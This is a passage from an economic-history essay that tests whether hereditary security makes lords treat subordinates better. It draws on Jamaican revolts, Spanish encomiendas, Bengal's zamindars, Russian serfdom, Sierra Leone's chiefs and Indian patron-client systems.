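Caribbean and American revolts partly support both Hume's view that resistance earns the weak some justice and Smith's view that fear hardens masters. In the 1730s, Jamaica's Maroons, communities of escaped slaves and their descendants in the mountains, fought the colonial forces to a standstill. Sheridan notes that the campaign against them cost at least £2,000 a month and that the colony taxed slave imports to help pay for it. In 1739 the British made peace and recognised the Maroons' freedom and land. The Maroons had won these enforceable claims by being hard to defeat, but in exchange they agreed to return runaways, which took from slaves on the plantations one of their best hopes of escape.

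After the revolution in Saint-Domingue, slaveholders elsewhere mostly turned to terror and tighter control. In 1795 the authorities in Spanish Louisiana broke up a planned rising at Pointe Coupée, hanged 23 slaves and displayed their heads along the Mississippi. Virginians linked a conspiracy of 1800, led by a blacksmith named Gabriel, to Saint-Domingue, and in 1806 they passed their law against freed slaves staying in the state. The revolution also worsened slaves' lives through the market, because Saint-Domingue's collapse helped create the boom in which Jamaican planters bought so many Africans in the 1790s and Mesopotamia's managers drove women into the cane fields.

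Southern whites reacted in the same way to Nat Turner's rising in Virginia in 1831, in which rebels killed about 55 white people. Militias and mobs killed many black people who had taken no part. Virginia's legislature debated ending slavery gradually, decided against it and then banned black preaching. Genovese dated the planters' efforts at humane reform from the same year. Some owners improved food and housing while the legislature took away meetings and preachers. This fits Hume's prediction that people lose their claims before they lose kind treatment. Johnson's less flattering description of the repeated panics over slave plots as a long counterinsurgency also fits these facts.

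Slaves gained more when a revolt frightened a government that did not own them. In 1823 thousands of slaves rose in Demerara, on the South American coast, after hearing rumours that their masters were hiding reforms granted by the king. Colonial troops crushed the revolt. Reports of the killings, and of a missionary who died in prison under sentence of death, helped turn opinion in Britain against the planters.

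The largest rising in Jamaica began on 27 December 1831. According to Ward, rebels damaged about a tenth of the sugar estates, and the militia and army reportedly killed around 500 of the island's 300,000 slaves. Ward found no sign that treatment had been getting worse on the estates that rebelled. Many of the leaders were Baptist converts who believed that Britain had already decided to free them, and their self-governing congregations gave them a way to organise. The planters, who had to live among the rebels, responded with executions, and white mobs wrecked the missionaries' chapels. Parliament wanted to prevent another revolt, and in 1833 it voted to abolish slavery and pay £20 million in compensation to the owners, with nothing for the slaves.

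## What happened when hereditary title was granted, refused or abolished

When Parliament abolished colonial slavery, it ended a kind of property that owners had expected to leave to their children. Other governments also changed, fairly abruptly, how long lords could expect to keep their power over the people below them. The Spanish Crown refused to make its colonists' power over Indian villages hereditary, the East India Company gave the landlords of Bengal permanent title, and the Russian emperor freed the nobles' serfs. Each time, some people had argued beforehand that subordinates did better under a lord with a lasting stake in them. The outcomes are a partial test of that argument, which also underlies Olson's stationary bandit.

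### The campaign for perpetual encomiendas

An encomienda was a grant of people without land. The Spanish Crown assigned the Indians of certain villages to a colonist, called an encomendero, who collected the tribute in goods and labour that they would otherwise have owed the king. In return he had to protect them, see to their religious instruction and supply armed men when the authorities called for them. He could not sell or mortgage the grant, and he needed royal permission to move the Indians elsewhere. The first grants in a new colony usually ran for three to five years. Later ones mostly ran for "two lives", the encomendero's and one heir's. In practice nobody held him responsible for how many of his Indians survived the grant.

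Someda (1981), in *Fray Bartolome de las Casas y el problema de la perpetuidad*, writes that the encomienda system had become practically slavery within ten years of its introduction on Hispaniola. In 1542 and 1543 Charles V tried to phase it out. Article 30 of his New Laws barred officials from making new grants and provided that a holder's Indians would pass to the Crown when he died. The viceroy in Mexico City, fearing trouble, put off publishing the article. In Peru the settlers rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, and in October 1545 Charles revoked the article.

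After saving their grants, the holders tried to turn them into family property. They argued that a man would treat his Indians better if he could leave them to his descendants. In 1550 Jerónimo de Aliaga, one of two envoys from Peru's settlers, also promised Charles a large sum to make the grants perpetual. If Charles refused, the envoys were to ask him to extend the grants for two more lifetimes.

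Charles had a special council discuss perpetuity at Valladolid that autumn. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican bishop who had been demanding the abolition of the encomienda since 1514, spoke against it. So did Pedro de la Gasca, the official who had defeated and executed Pizarro. The settlers' second envoy, the Dominican Tomás de San Martín, turned against the proposal he had been sent to support. But Vasco de Quiroga, a bishop who had founded hospital villages for Indians in Mexico, was in favour. The only surviving account of the debate is by the conquistador Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who held Indians in encomienda himself. The council left the decision until Charles returned to Spain.

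La Gasca sent inspectors to find out what Indians had paid under the Incas and what they were now paying, and he began setting legal limits on tribute. In 1549 he told the royal council that the encomenderos hated the limits and that nothing else would save the Indians. A royal order of the same year forbade encomenderos to take labour as part of the tribute, but La Gasca left Peru without publishing it because he expected a revolt. After the judges in Lima began to enforce the ban, an encomendero named Francisco Hernández Girón led a revolt in November 1553 in which about 500 Spaniards and 2,000 Indians died.

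None of this refutes the holders' argument for perpetuity, since men with short grants had every reason to take what they could quickly. But the Crown had only a promise of good behaviour from people who fought every rule requiring it. In 1560 Las Casas and another Dominican told the new king, Philip II, that the chiefs of Peru would pay 100,000 ducats more than the encomenderos' best offer if he kept their people under the Crown. The chiefs had their own reasons, because they collected tribute too and would have lost standing under a permanent lord. Even so, the people whom perpetuity was supposed to benefit were offering money to prevent it. Although Philip badly needed cash, he never made the grants perpetual across his colonies.

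### Did short grants wear people out?

Some economists think the encomenderos were right about incentives. Yeager (1995) argued in *Encomienda or Slavery?* that the limits on inheriting, selling and moving encomiendas encouraged colonists to use up Indian labour faster and so cost the Crown revenue.

Suppose a holder has 100 workers, each of whom earns him 10 pesos a year in the fields or 16 in the mines, and that one miner in ten dies each year and cannot be replaced. Over a three-year grant the fields bring in 3,000 pesos and the mines 4,336, so he chooses the mines. Over eleven years or more the fields bring in more in total, because so few miners are left.

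The example also weakens the argument for perpetual grants. A holder with two lives ahead of him could usually expect far more than eleven years, so he already had most of the incentive he said he needed. The first grants, of three to five years, gave the strongest incentive for destruction. Later holders may also have planned for a shorter period because they knew that the Crown had tried to abolish their grants once and might do it again without compensation.

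Yeager thought the Crown accepted the waste of temporary grants to secure its rule and satisfy an ideological bias against slavery. Pizarro's revolt had shown that a colonial nobility might rebel, and hereditary lords an ocean away would have been harder to control.

Other economists have proposed a darker explanation, in which the Crown gained from the destruction. Wealth that stayed in America attracted rival powers, and the Crown had to pay to defend it. Silver shipped to Spain was cheaper to guard. Temporary grants pushed colonists to turn Indian labour into silver quickly, much as a tax on wealth left in the colonies would have done. This would explain why Spain rejected the settlers' money and why it encouraged officials to place early encomiendas near mines. The later bans on forced labour and limits on tribute are harder to explain this way. Defenders of the theory say that these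 rules adjusted how fast labour was turned into silver as circumstances changed, but a theory that can explain both allowing forced labour and banning it is difficult to test.

Slavery is the obvious objection to blaming short grants for harsh treatment. Caribbean planters worked slaves to death as long as ships brought cheap replacements, even though they could leave those slaves to their heirs. In the example, an owner who could buy a new worker for less than 60 pesos would do best to keep using the mines forever.

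Disease also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Smallpox and measles killed Indians in villages under royal officials as well as those under encomenderos, so the collapse of the population does not show what effect the length of a grant had. The Crown also did not make grants perpetual in some provinces and temporary in others, which would have allowed a comparison. A closer test would compare villages whose grants were about to lapse with similar villages whose holders had just received their grants.

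### The Company's bargain with the zamindars

British officials in India had a similar argument two centuries later, in 1777, when Warren Hastings, the governor-general of Bengal, quarrelled with Philip Francis, a member of his council. Francis regarded the zamindars, or landlords, as the ancient owners of the soil. Hastings thought most of them were children, weak-minded or "absolute idiots" (Roy 2023, *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*). Historians have often traced the Permanent Settlement to European ideas about landed property, but Roy doubts that ideas alone explain why it took until 1793. The Company needed a steady income to pay a standing army, did not know what the landlords could afford, and lacked the money and the will to subdue them by force.

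In southern India officials argued more directly about the peasants. *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) describes how the Madras Board of Revenue defended landlords by arguing that a family with a long-term relationship with its peasants would take less from them than a passing government official. Thomas Munro, an administrator in the same province, wanted peasants to hold their land directly from the state, claiming this would protect them better from arbitrary demands. Each side said its own system was the ancient one. Munro went to London, won over the Company's directors and had the landlords' leases in Madras replaced after 1820.

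*The Bengal Permanent Settlement Regulation, 1793*, fixed the tax for landlords and their heirs, let them sell or give away their land without asking the government, and let them keep any gain from better farming. In return, the East India Company's governor-general expected them to treat the cultivators, known as ryots or raiyats, with "good faith and moderation", and to make their rent collectors do the same.

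Under the same law, which lawyers numbered *Regulation 1*, a landlord who paid late faced auction even after a drought or flood. The law set no penalty for neglecting the duty of moderation, and the governor-general only reserved the right to make further laws to protect cultivators. A zamindar whose tenants had lost their crop therefore had to choose between pressing them for rent and risking his estate.

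The landlords were therefore safe from a ruler who might raise their taxes, but they could still lose their estates after a bad season. Most of the greatest families lost theirs within seven years, so Bengal is not evidence of how landlords behaved when they had nothing to fear. It is evidence only of how those who survived the auctions behaved with heritable title and a fixed tax.

Most accounts of what followed are grim. Banerjee and Iyer describe landlords with a more or less free hand over rents and evictions. The tax stayed the same as prices and harvests rose, so landlords kept the difference and grew rich. Banglapedia notes that cultivators did not get the fixed rate their landlords had. Regulations of 1799 and 1812 gave landlords harsh powers over tenants who fell behind. On this account, the Company had given a small class a hereditary right to exploit millions of people and had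 left itself little reason to stop them.

### Landlord districts after the landlords had gone

Banerjee and Iyer tried to measure the damage by comparing districts that the British had placed under landlords with districts where they taxed peasants or village bodies directly. Their data on 166 districts come mostly from the decades after independence in 1947, when India's states had abolished the landlords' position. Non-landlord districts did better, with wheat yields 23 per cent higher, for example, and infant mortality 40 per cent lower.

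The British might have put landlords in districts that were already poorer, so Banerjee and Iyer looked for differences in the choice of system that had nothing to do with the land. Most districts where Britain took over the land tax between 1820 and 1856 were not put under landlords, largely because officials in those years had adopted Munro's views. Comparing districts by the date of takeover gave similar results, as did comparing 35 districts chosen so that every landlord district had a non-landlord neighbour.

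But the figures from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the landlords still ruled, show no disadvantage for their districts. The gap opened in the late 1960s, when high-yielding seeds reached Indian farms. Banerjee and Iyer suggest that memories of oppression had left villagers and local elites unable to work together, so their districts were worse at claiming roads, schools and health centres from the state. This may well be true, but it concerns the landlords' legacy, and we can learn little from it about the rents or beatings of 1850.

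Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen (2012), in *On The Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India*, disputed Banerjee and Iyer's classification of most of the Central Provinces as wholly landlord country. In the settlements of the 1860s, the British had made village headmen proprietors there, but had also given many tenants legal protection and fixed the rents of some. Iversen and colleagues used settlement reports and district gazetteers to calculate the share of land with protected occupants, which was 58 per cent in Nagpur and about 10 per cent in Mandla. With the corrected figures, the farming advantage of non-landlord districts largely disappeared.

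*The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024) extended the comparison to 2011. The gaps in irrigation and in the use of improved rice and wheat had closed or become too small to distinguish from chance, while the gap in fertiliser use had more than doubled since the 1980s. Yields of thirteen major crops were still about 20 per cent higher in non-landlord districts. The comparison by date of takeover was less clear for these later years, with a reliable advantage only in wheat. Iyer and Weir used the original study's classification of districts, so the objection about the Central Provinces also applies to their update.

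The dispute over the Central Provinces is relevant to more than agricultural statistics because it concerns landlords with hereditary title whose tenants also had secure tenure. Grouping them with landlords who could evict at will assumes that only the landlord's rights matter.

### Rents that hardly moved

Nagar (2026), in *The Myth of Extractive Indian Landlordism*, makes a similar but stronger argument about Bengal itself, that the zamindars never managed to squeeze most of their tenants because they had let the land on permanent leases at fixed cash rents. He collected 2,637 records of rent per acre between 1790 and 1940, mainly from a gazetteer of the 1870s, government surveys and court cases, and adjusted for differences between districts. The average rent was about 2.8 rupees an acre in the 1790s and 3.3 rupees in the 1930s.

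Rice prices rose much more than rents, so rents measured in unhusked rice were less than a third of their early nineteenth-century level by the twentieth century. In 1939 the average permanent tenant paid 6.7 per cent of the value of his crop. In Howrah district, near Calcutta, the figure was 16 per cent, and in Faridpur in the east it was below 5 per cent.

Nagar attributes this to the leases. A tenant with a permanent lease could pass it to his children and usually sell it, and the landlord could not evict him as long as he paid his rent. When the price of rice rose, the tenant kept the gain. Landlords had agreed to such terms partly to get forest and wasteland cleared, since nobody would do that work for a short lease. By about 1880 the tenants' share in the land was worth more than the landlords'.

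The courts could enforce these bargains, and landlords used the courts too, bringing around 100,000 suits in 1912 over rent debts of under ten rupees. Nagar reasons that low rents would not have lasted if landlords had been able to evict tenants by force or fraud whenever they liked, because they could have charged each new tenant the full market rent. Legislation also explains little of the fall in real rents, most of which came before the Bengal Tenancy Act of 1885, the first law to protect tenants comprehensively. A settlement officer in Mymensingh district wrote that the Act made no immediate difference.

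Some parts of the case are weaker. *Regulation XLIV* of 1793 barred landlords from granting leases of more than ten years until the government removed the limit in 1812. Tenants in the first two decades therefore had to rely more on custom than on written permanent leases, and a surveyor who visited the courts around 1810 found that they did not always side with tenants. Peasants also protected themselves by forming alliances against landlords in eastern Bengal in the 1870s and 1880s. These may have kept some rents down, though rents began falling long before that.

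Nagar's figures also cover only rent. They leave out any illegal levies a landlord's agent demanded on top of it, any fees he charged when a holding changed hands, and any beatings. Low rent is therefore compatible with the summonses and torture that Banglapedia reports after 1859. Anyone who bought a permanent tenancy late in the century also paid for its low rent through the purchase price, so the gain went mainly to the families already in possession when prices rose.

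The people with least security gained nothing from the fall. Many permanent tenants let their land to others, and by the 1930s what a cultivator paid depended heavily on his position. These are Nagar's round figures for an acre that produced a crop worth 50 rupees:

| Cultivator | Paid to | Rupees per acre | Share of the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent tenant (raiyat) | Zamindar or an intermediate leaseholder | 3.5 | 7% |
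| Under-tenant (under-raiyat) | A permanent tenant | 7 | 14% |
| Sharecropper | Usually a permanent tenant | 25 | 50% |

A permanent tenant who put a sharecropper on his acre collected 25 rupees, passed on 3.5 and kept the remaining 21.5 without farming the land himself. Part of the sharecropper's payment compensated the tenant for sharing the risk of a poor harvest, but the gap is far too wide for risk alone to explain.

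Bengal thus had two sets of hereditary superiors. The zamindars, despite their grand titles, took little from their tenants, whom the courts protected. Permanent tenants had modest titles but took half the crop from their sharecroppers, who had hardly any legal protection. Some permanent tenants must have remembered being poor themselves, and they lived much closer to their sharecroppers, but sympathy of the kind Adam Smith expected between a small farmer and his labourer did not bring the rent down.

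Nagar's findings are also hard to reconcile with Olson's argument, which implies that secure owners should have built canals and drains. The zamindars seldom did. Heritable title gave them a long time horizon, but their cash rents were fixed, so the benefit of a better harvest went to the tenants. A landlord would have had to buy out his tenants before an investment paid off.

These historians still disagree mainly about how heavy the tax was. Roy holds that the Company set it above what most zamindars could pay, while Nagar estimates that it took closer to a third of their rents. Nagar points out that the low auction prices usually cited as evidence of a crushing tax come from estates in trouble, whose agents often rigged the bidding to buy the land back cheaply. If he is right, a careful zamindar was safer than the early ruin of the great families suggests, and Bengal comes closer to being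 a test of secure rule. It would still not be a fair test of how landlords treat people at their mercy, because so many of the tenants were not in that position.

### The Russian lord's duty to feed his serfs

Russian serfs had no courts to rely on. Under the Law Code of 1649 they belonged, with their children, to the estate on which they lived, and over the next century owners came to buy and sell them like other property. *Serfdom and State Power in Imperial Russia* (Bartlett, 2003) finds few legal limits on the owners. Owners could not kill a serf, and a law of 1734 required them to look after their peasants during famine.

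The nobles' position grew more secure during the eighteenth century. Peter the Great had made them serve the state for life, but in 1762 they gained the right not to serve, and a charter of 1785 guaranteed their property without requiring service. Serfs meanwhile lost the right to make contracts, to pay their own taxes and to swear allegiance to the ruler. In 1762 Catherine II promised landlords that she would protect their estates and keep the peasants in submission, and in 1765 she let owners send disobedient serfs to penal servitude in Siberia (*Two Decrees*). The nobles' security and their power over their serfs grew together, but the same rulers granted both, so the greater security did not necessarily cause the greater power.

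The duty to feed serfs formally remained in place throughout. The historian Lust notes that Russia's rulers accepted that good government feeds its people in bad years, and they combined regulation with free trade in grain and public works. But the government and the German-speaking nobles of the Baltic provinces kept trying to pass the cost on to peasant communities. Among lords, owners of large estates seem to have given most of the help. A noble with a dozen serfs might have no grain to spare when they needed it.

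Defenders of serfdom emphasised the lord's self-interest more than his legal duty. The historian Nikolai Karamzin told the emperor Alexander I in 1811 that the serfs of a sensible landlord were happier than peasants on state land, because they had a vigilant protector who lived nearby. He argued that, if freed, they would fall victim to drink and corrupt officials. Bartlett agrees that an owner usually gained nothing by ruining his peasants. Some western travellers thought that Russian serfs lived better than the Irish poor, and one modern scholar has described the Russian peasant of the 1780s as living in "rude abundance".

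Serfdom still discouraged effort, because any success a serf had would belong to his master. In the 1760s August Ludwig Schlözer, a German scholar in St Petersburg, scolded his young manservant for being drunk and urged him to use his talents and rise in the world. The man replied, "I am a serf," and Schlözer could think of nothing to say.

### Russia after emancipation

Defeat in the Crimean War helped convince the Russian government to abolish serfdom, and in 1861 Alexander II freed more than 23 million people on hard terms. Former serfs had to pay over decades for their allotments of land, which in most provinces the village commune held jointly and redistributed from time to time. The nobles received compensation and kept a large part of their estates. They could no longer command the former serfs' labour and no longer had any duty to feed them.

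Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, relied on the uneven spread of serfdom across Russia. By 1858 nearly half of the country's peasants lived on state land and had never belonged to a noble, and some provinces had few serfs. If emancipation had an effect, it should have been largest where serfs had been most numerous.

To illustrate the method with made-up numbers, suppose that harvests rose from 40 units before 1861 to 52 afterwards in a province where most peasants were serfs, and from 50 to 55 in a province with hardly any serfs. The first province gained 12 and the second 5. Better weather or new railways might account for the 5 in both places, so the estimated effect of emancipation is the other 7. In an early version of the study, from 2015, Markevich and Zhuravskaya also allowed for regions of the empire already growing at different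 speeds.

Before Russia freed its serfs in 1861, provinces with many serfs lagged behind those with mostly free labour. Afterwards they partly caught up. The reform substantially raised farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition. In a working paper, Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimated that Russia would have been about 50 per cent richer by 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820, though an estimate spanning more than ninety years depends on many assumptions.

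Evidence on nutrition bears most directly on Karamzin's claim. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, people born to former serf families after emancipation were on average 0.78 centimetres taller than they would have been under serfdom. The gain is small, but it indicates that peasants ate better on average after emancipation, whereas Karamzin's argument implies that heights should have fallen.

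Markevich and Zhuravskaya think that the farms improved mainly because emancipation ended what economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a serf grows 100 sacks of grain and owes his lord 40. One year he works harder, grows 120 and keeps 80. The lord now knows what the land can produce and raises the dues to 60, so the serf has to grow 120 sacks to keep the 60 he had before. A serf who foresees this does not grow the extra grain, or hides it. Communal tenure after 1861 had a similar but milder effect, because a family that improved its strips might lose them at the next redistribution. Productivity grew more slowly in communes that redistributed land.

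A lord with a long time horizon would do better if he could make a binding promise never to raise the dues. He would give up his claim to the extra 20 sacks, but his serfs would then have a reason to grow them, and he might gain a share through trade or a higher fixed charge agreed at the start. But a serf could not hold him to the promise, and his heir might ignore it. The landlords of Bengal made such a promise in their permanent leases, and the courts enforced it when they came to regret it. The argument for secure rule therefore has a gap, because a secure lord may have good reason to restrain himself and still be unable to convince anyone that he will.

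The Russian evidence has limits. Provinces with many serfs lay mostly in the older, central parts of the empire, and allowing for regional trends may not have removed every difference between them and other provinces. The government also reformed the courts and local administration in the 1860s, which may have helped former serfs more than people who had never been under a lord. Most importantly, emancipation took power away from lords without making their rank much less secure. They remained nobles, and few of them can have expected to become peasants either before 1861 or after it.

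Averages also obscure what happened to the serfs who depended most on their lord's duty to support them. Most household serfs, such as cooks and coachmen, received no land at emancipation, and old servants could no longer claim their keep. In 1891 the harvest failed across the Volga region and the black-soil provinces, and about 400,000 people died in the famine and the epidemics that followed. The state, local councils and volunteers organised relief, but former owners had no legal duty to help. Nobody kept a reliable count of the serfs whose masters let them starve in famines before 1861, so there is no good way to tell whether the old duty would have saved more people.

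## Surveys and fieldwork in villages ruled by hereditary elites

Social scientists have questioned people who live under hereditary elites today. Economists have surveyed thousands of households in Sierra Leone and western India, and anthropologists have spent months or years in single villages. They have recorded the opinions of subordinates, which law codes and plantation papers mostly lack. These opinions are hard to interpret because villagers sometimes think best of the elites that do least for them.

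### One ruling family or twelve

In 1896 Britain declared a protectorate over the interior of Sierra Leone, in West Africa, and governed it through local rulers called paramount chiefs. A chief collected taxes, judged disputes, controlled land and could make people do unpaid "communal labour". The law also made him responsible for his people's general welfare. Chiefs and their headmen were the only real local government in the countryside until 2004, when the country set up elected councils. Chiefs hold office for life, and local notables elect each new one only from families that had ruling status before independence in 1961.

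*Chiefs* (Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson, 2013) uses the number of ruling families in a chiefdom, which ranges from one to twelve, to measure how freely its chief could rule. A chief from the only ruling family can neglect his duties and still expect a relative to succeed him, but where there are several families, the notables can turn to another. In Sogbini, the Bio family had held the chieftaincy since the first treaty with the British. Local people said the last Bio chief spent more time on drink than on administration, and in 2009 the chieftaincy went to the Bayos, the only other ruling family.

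The number of ruling families therefore measures how secure a chief's family is against rivals. It is a poor measure of the risk of role reversal, since a Bio who loses an election still belongs to a ruling family and does not become an ordinary farmer. A sole ruling family can be very secure. In 1983 Sierra Leone's president imposed an outsider on Mandu, which had only one ruling family. Rebels murdered the outsider in 1991, and today nobody recognises his relatives as a ruling family.

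Acemoglu and colleagues needed to show that chiefdoms with many ruling families had not been richer from the start. Local researchers visited all 149 chiefdoms and interviewed elders known as "encyclopedias", who preserve oral history. In many chiefdoms, the number of ruling families resulted from accidents of birth. The founder of Bagbo had no sons, so power passed to his deputy and then to the son of one of his daughters, and Bagbo now has four ruling families. Simbaru has only one, because it has always had a male heir. The number of families was also not clearly related to the taxes that the British assessed around 1900.

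To check whether power was less concentrated in chiefdoms with more families, Acemoglu and colleagues squared each family's share of the remembered chiefs and added the squares. A chiefdom where one family supplied all six chiefs scores 1, and one where two families supplied three each scores 0.5. Scores fell as the number of families rose, but that number accounted for only a fifth to a third of the variation. Counting families is a rough measure of concentration, since one strong family can keep winning against several weak ones.

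The quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest ruling families had 1.8 on average, and the quarter with the most had 7.7. The estimates imply these differences between them:

| Outcome | Change from 1.8 to 7.7 ruling families |
|---|---|
| People who can read and write | up about 7 points, from a base of 37% |
| People working outside farming | up 2.3 points, from a base of 11% |
| Young children with moderate or severe anaemia | down 13 points |
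| People attending community meetings | down about 12 points |
| People helping to clear roads | down about 12 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few rivals. In the literacy estimate, a second ruling family adds about 3.5 points and an eighth adds less than one. This fits the idea that it matters most whether a chief has any serious competitor, but it fits less well with Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier model, in which rulers whom nobody can threaten have little reason to block development.

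The 7-point literacy gap comes from comparing chiefdoms within the same district, and it shrinks by about a point after allowing for rivers, railways and other geography. Simple averages for the two groups differ by only about 2 points. A different survey found a gap in the same direction in children's health, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Chiefs probably affected the people below them through land and schools. In chiefdoms with fewer ruling families, rice farmers more often had to ask the chief for permission to use their plots, and people born elsewhere were less likely to have the right to sell land. Chiefs also controlled much of the money for schools. In 1948 a British official, Lord Hailey, found that local administrations spent 58 per cent of their revenue on administration, mostly payments to chiefs, office-holders and members of the courts. Only 56 of the 128 for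 which he had figures set aside anything for education. Chiefs still had a legal duty to look after their people, but the people below them had no way to enforce it.

### Why villagers respect the most secure chiefs

A national survey in Sierra Leone asked household heads whether citizens should question their leaders more or have more respect for authority. Where there were fewer ruling families, more people chose respect. People in these places were also more likely to think that only older people are mature enough to lead, which mostly means siding with the chiefs' establishment against the young. They also joined more labour gangs and secret societies, and the secret societies help settle disputes and allocate land.

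Acemoglu and colleagues explain this by villagers' dependence on the chief. A villager who needs land or a favourable court hearing spends years building a relationship with the chief by going to his meetings and working on his projects. Weakening the chief would waste that effort, so the villager has reason to defend his authority. The chief can also use meetings to monitor people and tell them what to do. One paramount chief, asked whether he could influence how people voted in national elections, replied, "if I say left they go left, if I say right they go right."

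They considered another explanation, that people under an unchecked chief organise to defend themselves, but such people would hardly want more respect for authority. Fear is harder to rule out, because villagers may give a stranger with a questionnaire the safe answer if they know what has happened to people who complained. In 1966 councillors from Yawbeko chiefdom complained to the government that their chief had taken land unfairly and forced people to work without pay on roads that would benefit his farms. They said that people who resisted had been tortured, fined and locked up. The district officer closed the matter and warned the councillors never to behave that way again, and they had to sign an apology.

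The respect may also be sincere and unrelated to dependence. An anthropologist who studied sixteen chiefdoms in the 1970s found widespread consensus and little open conflict in Simbaru, which had one ruling family, but bitter contests in several chiefdoms with more than one. People may value a quiet village and cooperate more readily where elections do not divide it. The survey also asked about authority in general, not about a particular chief. Under any of these readings, respect for an elite is poor evidence that it treats people well. We should therefore be cautious about old reports of contented serfs and slaves, who had far more to lose by complaining.

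### Maratha landlords and the price of insurance

The Marathas, the historically dominant landowning caste of Maharashtra in western India, supplied 55 per cent of the members of the state's legislative assembly between 1962 and 2004. But Maharashtra's villages elect their own councils, and poor people can outvote landlords. *Clientelism in Indian Villages* (Anderson, Francois and Kotwal, 2015) found that these elections were free, well attended and honestly counted, yet small elites still blocked policies that would have helped the poor majority.

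Their survey covered about 9,000 households in 300 villages. In 59 per cent of the villages, Marathas owned more land than any other caste. In the others the largest landowners usually belonged to the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes that excludes the former untouchables. The two sets of villages had similar soil and climate. Anderson, Francois and colleagues (2015), in *One Kind of Democracy*, describe how they differed:

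- Labourers earned 8 to 10 per cent less a day where Marathas dominated, and did not work noticeably more or fewer days.
- Crop yields from the monsoon season were worth over 7,000 rupees more per acre, and farmers made higher profits.
- People were more likely to say that they could trust others in the village and that large landowners would not cheat them. They were also 18 percentage points more likely to have given money or labour to village projects in the past year.
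- The state's employment guarantee scheme, which was supposed to provide paid public work to anyone who wanted it, operated about 8 per cent less often. Only a fifth of all the villages had it at all.

Anderson and colleagues think that landlords trade insurance for votes. A labourer whose child falls ill or whose daughter is about to marry needs money quickly and may have nowhere else to get it. A Maratha landlord can provide it, or use his contacts to find the child a hospital bed. In return, the labourer votes for the landlord's candidates. The ballot is secret, but a village of about 400 households is divided into five or six wards, so it is not hard to guess how someone voted. The landlords then use the village council to block schemes that would raise wages.

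An invented example shows why this might suit a landlord. Suppose he employs ten labourers for 150 days a year and would otherwise have to pay each of them 100 rupees a day. Paying 9 per cent less saves him 13,500 rupees a year. If one labourer a year needs 5,000 rupees for an emergency, the landlord can give it outright and still keep 8,500. Together the labourers give up more than twice as much in wages as this insurance pays out. Each may still accept the bargain, because none knows who will have the next emergency and none can raise 5,000 rupees alone.

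Kalidas Aapet, a farmer and activist, said that landlords had a duty to give, which he called *daanat*, and that they did give when labourers came to them about weddings and illnesses. He also said that Maratha farmers in a belt of villages along the Godavari river had stopped the government from building roads, because road work would have drawn labourers away from the fields. The roads went ahead only with workers from outside. A protective norm had evidently survived under a secure elite, but it also helped the elite keep out a public scheme that would have given labourers a claim of their own.

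Other evidence suggests that patrons do not always keep their clients away from public work. Bhattacharya, Kar and Nandi (2016), in *Local institutional structure and clientelistic access to employment*, found that clients in three Indian states had better access than other households to jobs under the national scheme that succeeded Maharashtra's. Both findings could be true, since landlords may keep the scheme small in their village and make sure their own clients get the few jobs. The Maharashtra comparison is also between one landowning elite and another, so it cannot show how labourers would fare without landlords.

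### Hereditary service between castes

Landlords were also obliged to give under jajmani, a system in which families of different castes exchanged services. INFLIBNET, an Indian university library network, describes the ties between patrons and clients as enduring and often hereditary. The best-known account of jajmani is *The Hindu Jajmani System* (1936) by William Wiser, an American missionary who lived in a north Indian village he called Karimpur. A landowning family there, the *jajman*, had its own barber, carpenter, potter and washerman. It paid them mainly in grain after each harvest and gave them food and presents at weddings and festivals. When a barber died, his sons inherited his patrons.

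Some craftsmen were secure under this system. A landowner who dismissed his washerman might be unable to replace him, because the caste protected its members' inherited customers. Wiser thought everyone gained something from the exchange. The anthropologist Thomas Beidelman, comparing many villages in 1959, argued that the landowners held most of the power because everyone else needed their grain. Field labourers were in the weakest position because they were numerous and had no special skill, so a boycott by their caste was a much smaller threat than one by a district's few washermen.

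The historian Peter Mayer argued in 1993 that the family-to-family jajmani system Wiser described, though often called ancient, emerged in northern India only in the late nineteenth century. Before that, he argued, village servants worked for the community as a whole. If he is right, jajmani is weaker evidence that protective norms can last for many centuries. It declined quickly in the twentieth century, when landowners could buy factory goods and pay for work in cash.

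### The halis of south Gujarat

In the early 1960s, the Dutch sociologist Jan Breman studied a harsher hereditary tie in two villages in south Gujarat. In *Patronage and Exploitation* (1974) he described how landlords of the Anavil Brahmin caste had kept farm servants, called *halis*, from the Dubla community, one of India's tribal groups. A young Dubla who wanted to marry borrowed the cost of the wedding from a landlord and went to work for him. His wife cleaned the landlord's house and cowshed. The couple's debt grew over the years, and nobody expected them to repay it. When their son wanted to marry, the landlord usually lent him the money too, and the son also became a *hali*.

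The landlord gave the family grain, some meals and clothes, and a place to build a hut. He was also supposed to help when they were ill and to give them grain when there was no work. He did this partly because his crops needed many workers at certain times, but Breman thought that landlords kept more servants than their fields required because having many dependants showed their rank. The *halis* accepted the arrangement because a day labourer, though he might be free to leave, could starve in the slack months. Breman concluded that the tie was both patronage and exploitation, and that it could not be understood as only one of them.

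Patronage then faded, and Breman traced several causes that reinforced one another:

1. Railways and growing towns gave landlords a market for their crops. Grain that had once fed dependants could now earn money, so every meal had a visible cost.
2. Under British rule a landlord no longer needed a large following to hold his own against rivals.
3. Anavils began to send their sons to college and into town jobs. They now won prestige through education and urban comforts, and a yard full of servants added little to it.
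4. Some turned to crops such as mangoes, which need little labour for most of the year. For the busy weeks they could hire migrants or local people by the day.
5. Dublas became less willing to behave as servants, partly because followers of Gandhi and later politicians encouraged them to think of themselves as free.

The landlords shed more of their obligations than the Dublas did. Landless families still had to borrow for weddings and in months without work, and a landlord could still use an advance to secure a man's labour at harvest. So some farm servants remained in debt to employers who no longer guaranteed them food. Breman later found that agents for the region's sugar factories also recruited migrant cane cutters with advances, binding them for a season with no promise of care afterwards.

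The Anavils gained less than before from having dependants, though they were no less secure against the Dublas, who were never likely to take their land. This partly supports the replacement rule, because cheap seasonal labour made each servant easier to replace. It also supports Tocqueville's view that honour can oblige superiors to protect their own people, and it suggests how such protection ends. Once the Anavils wanted the admiration of townspeople more than that of other landlords, honour no longer required them to feed anyone in the slack season.

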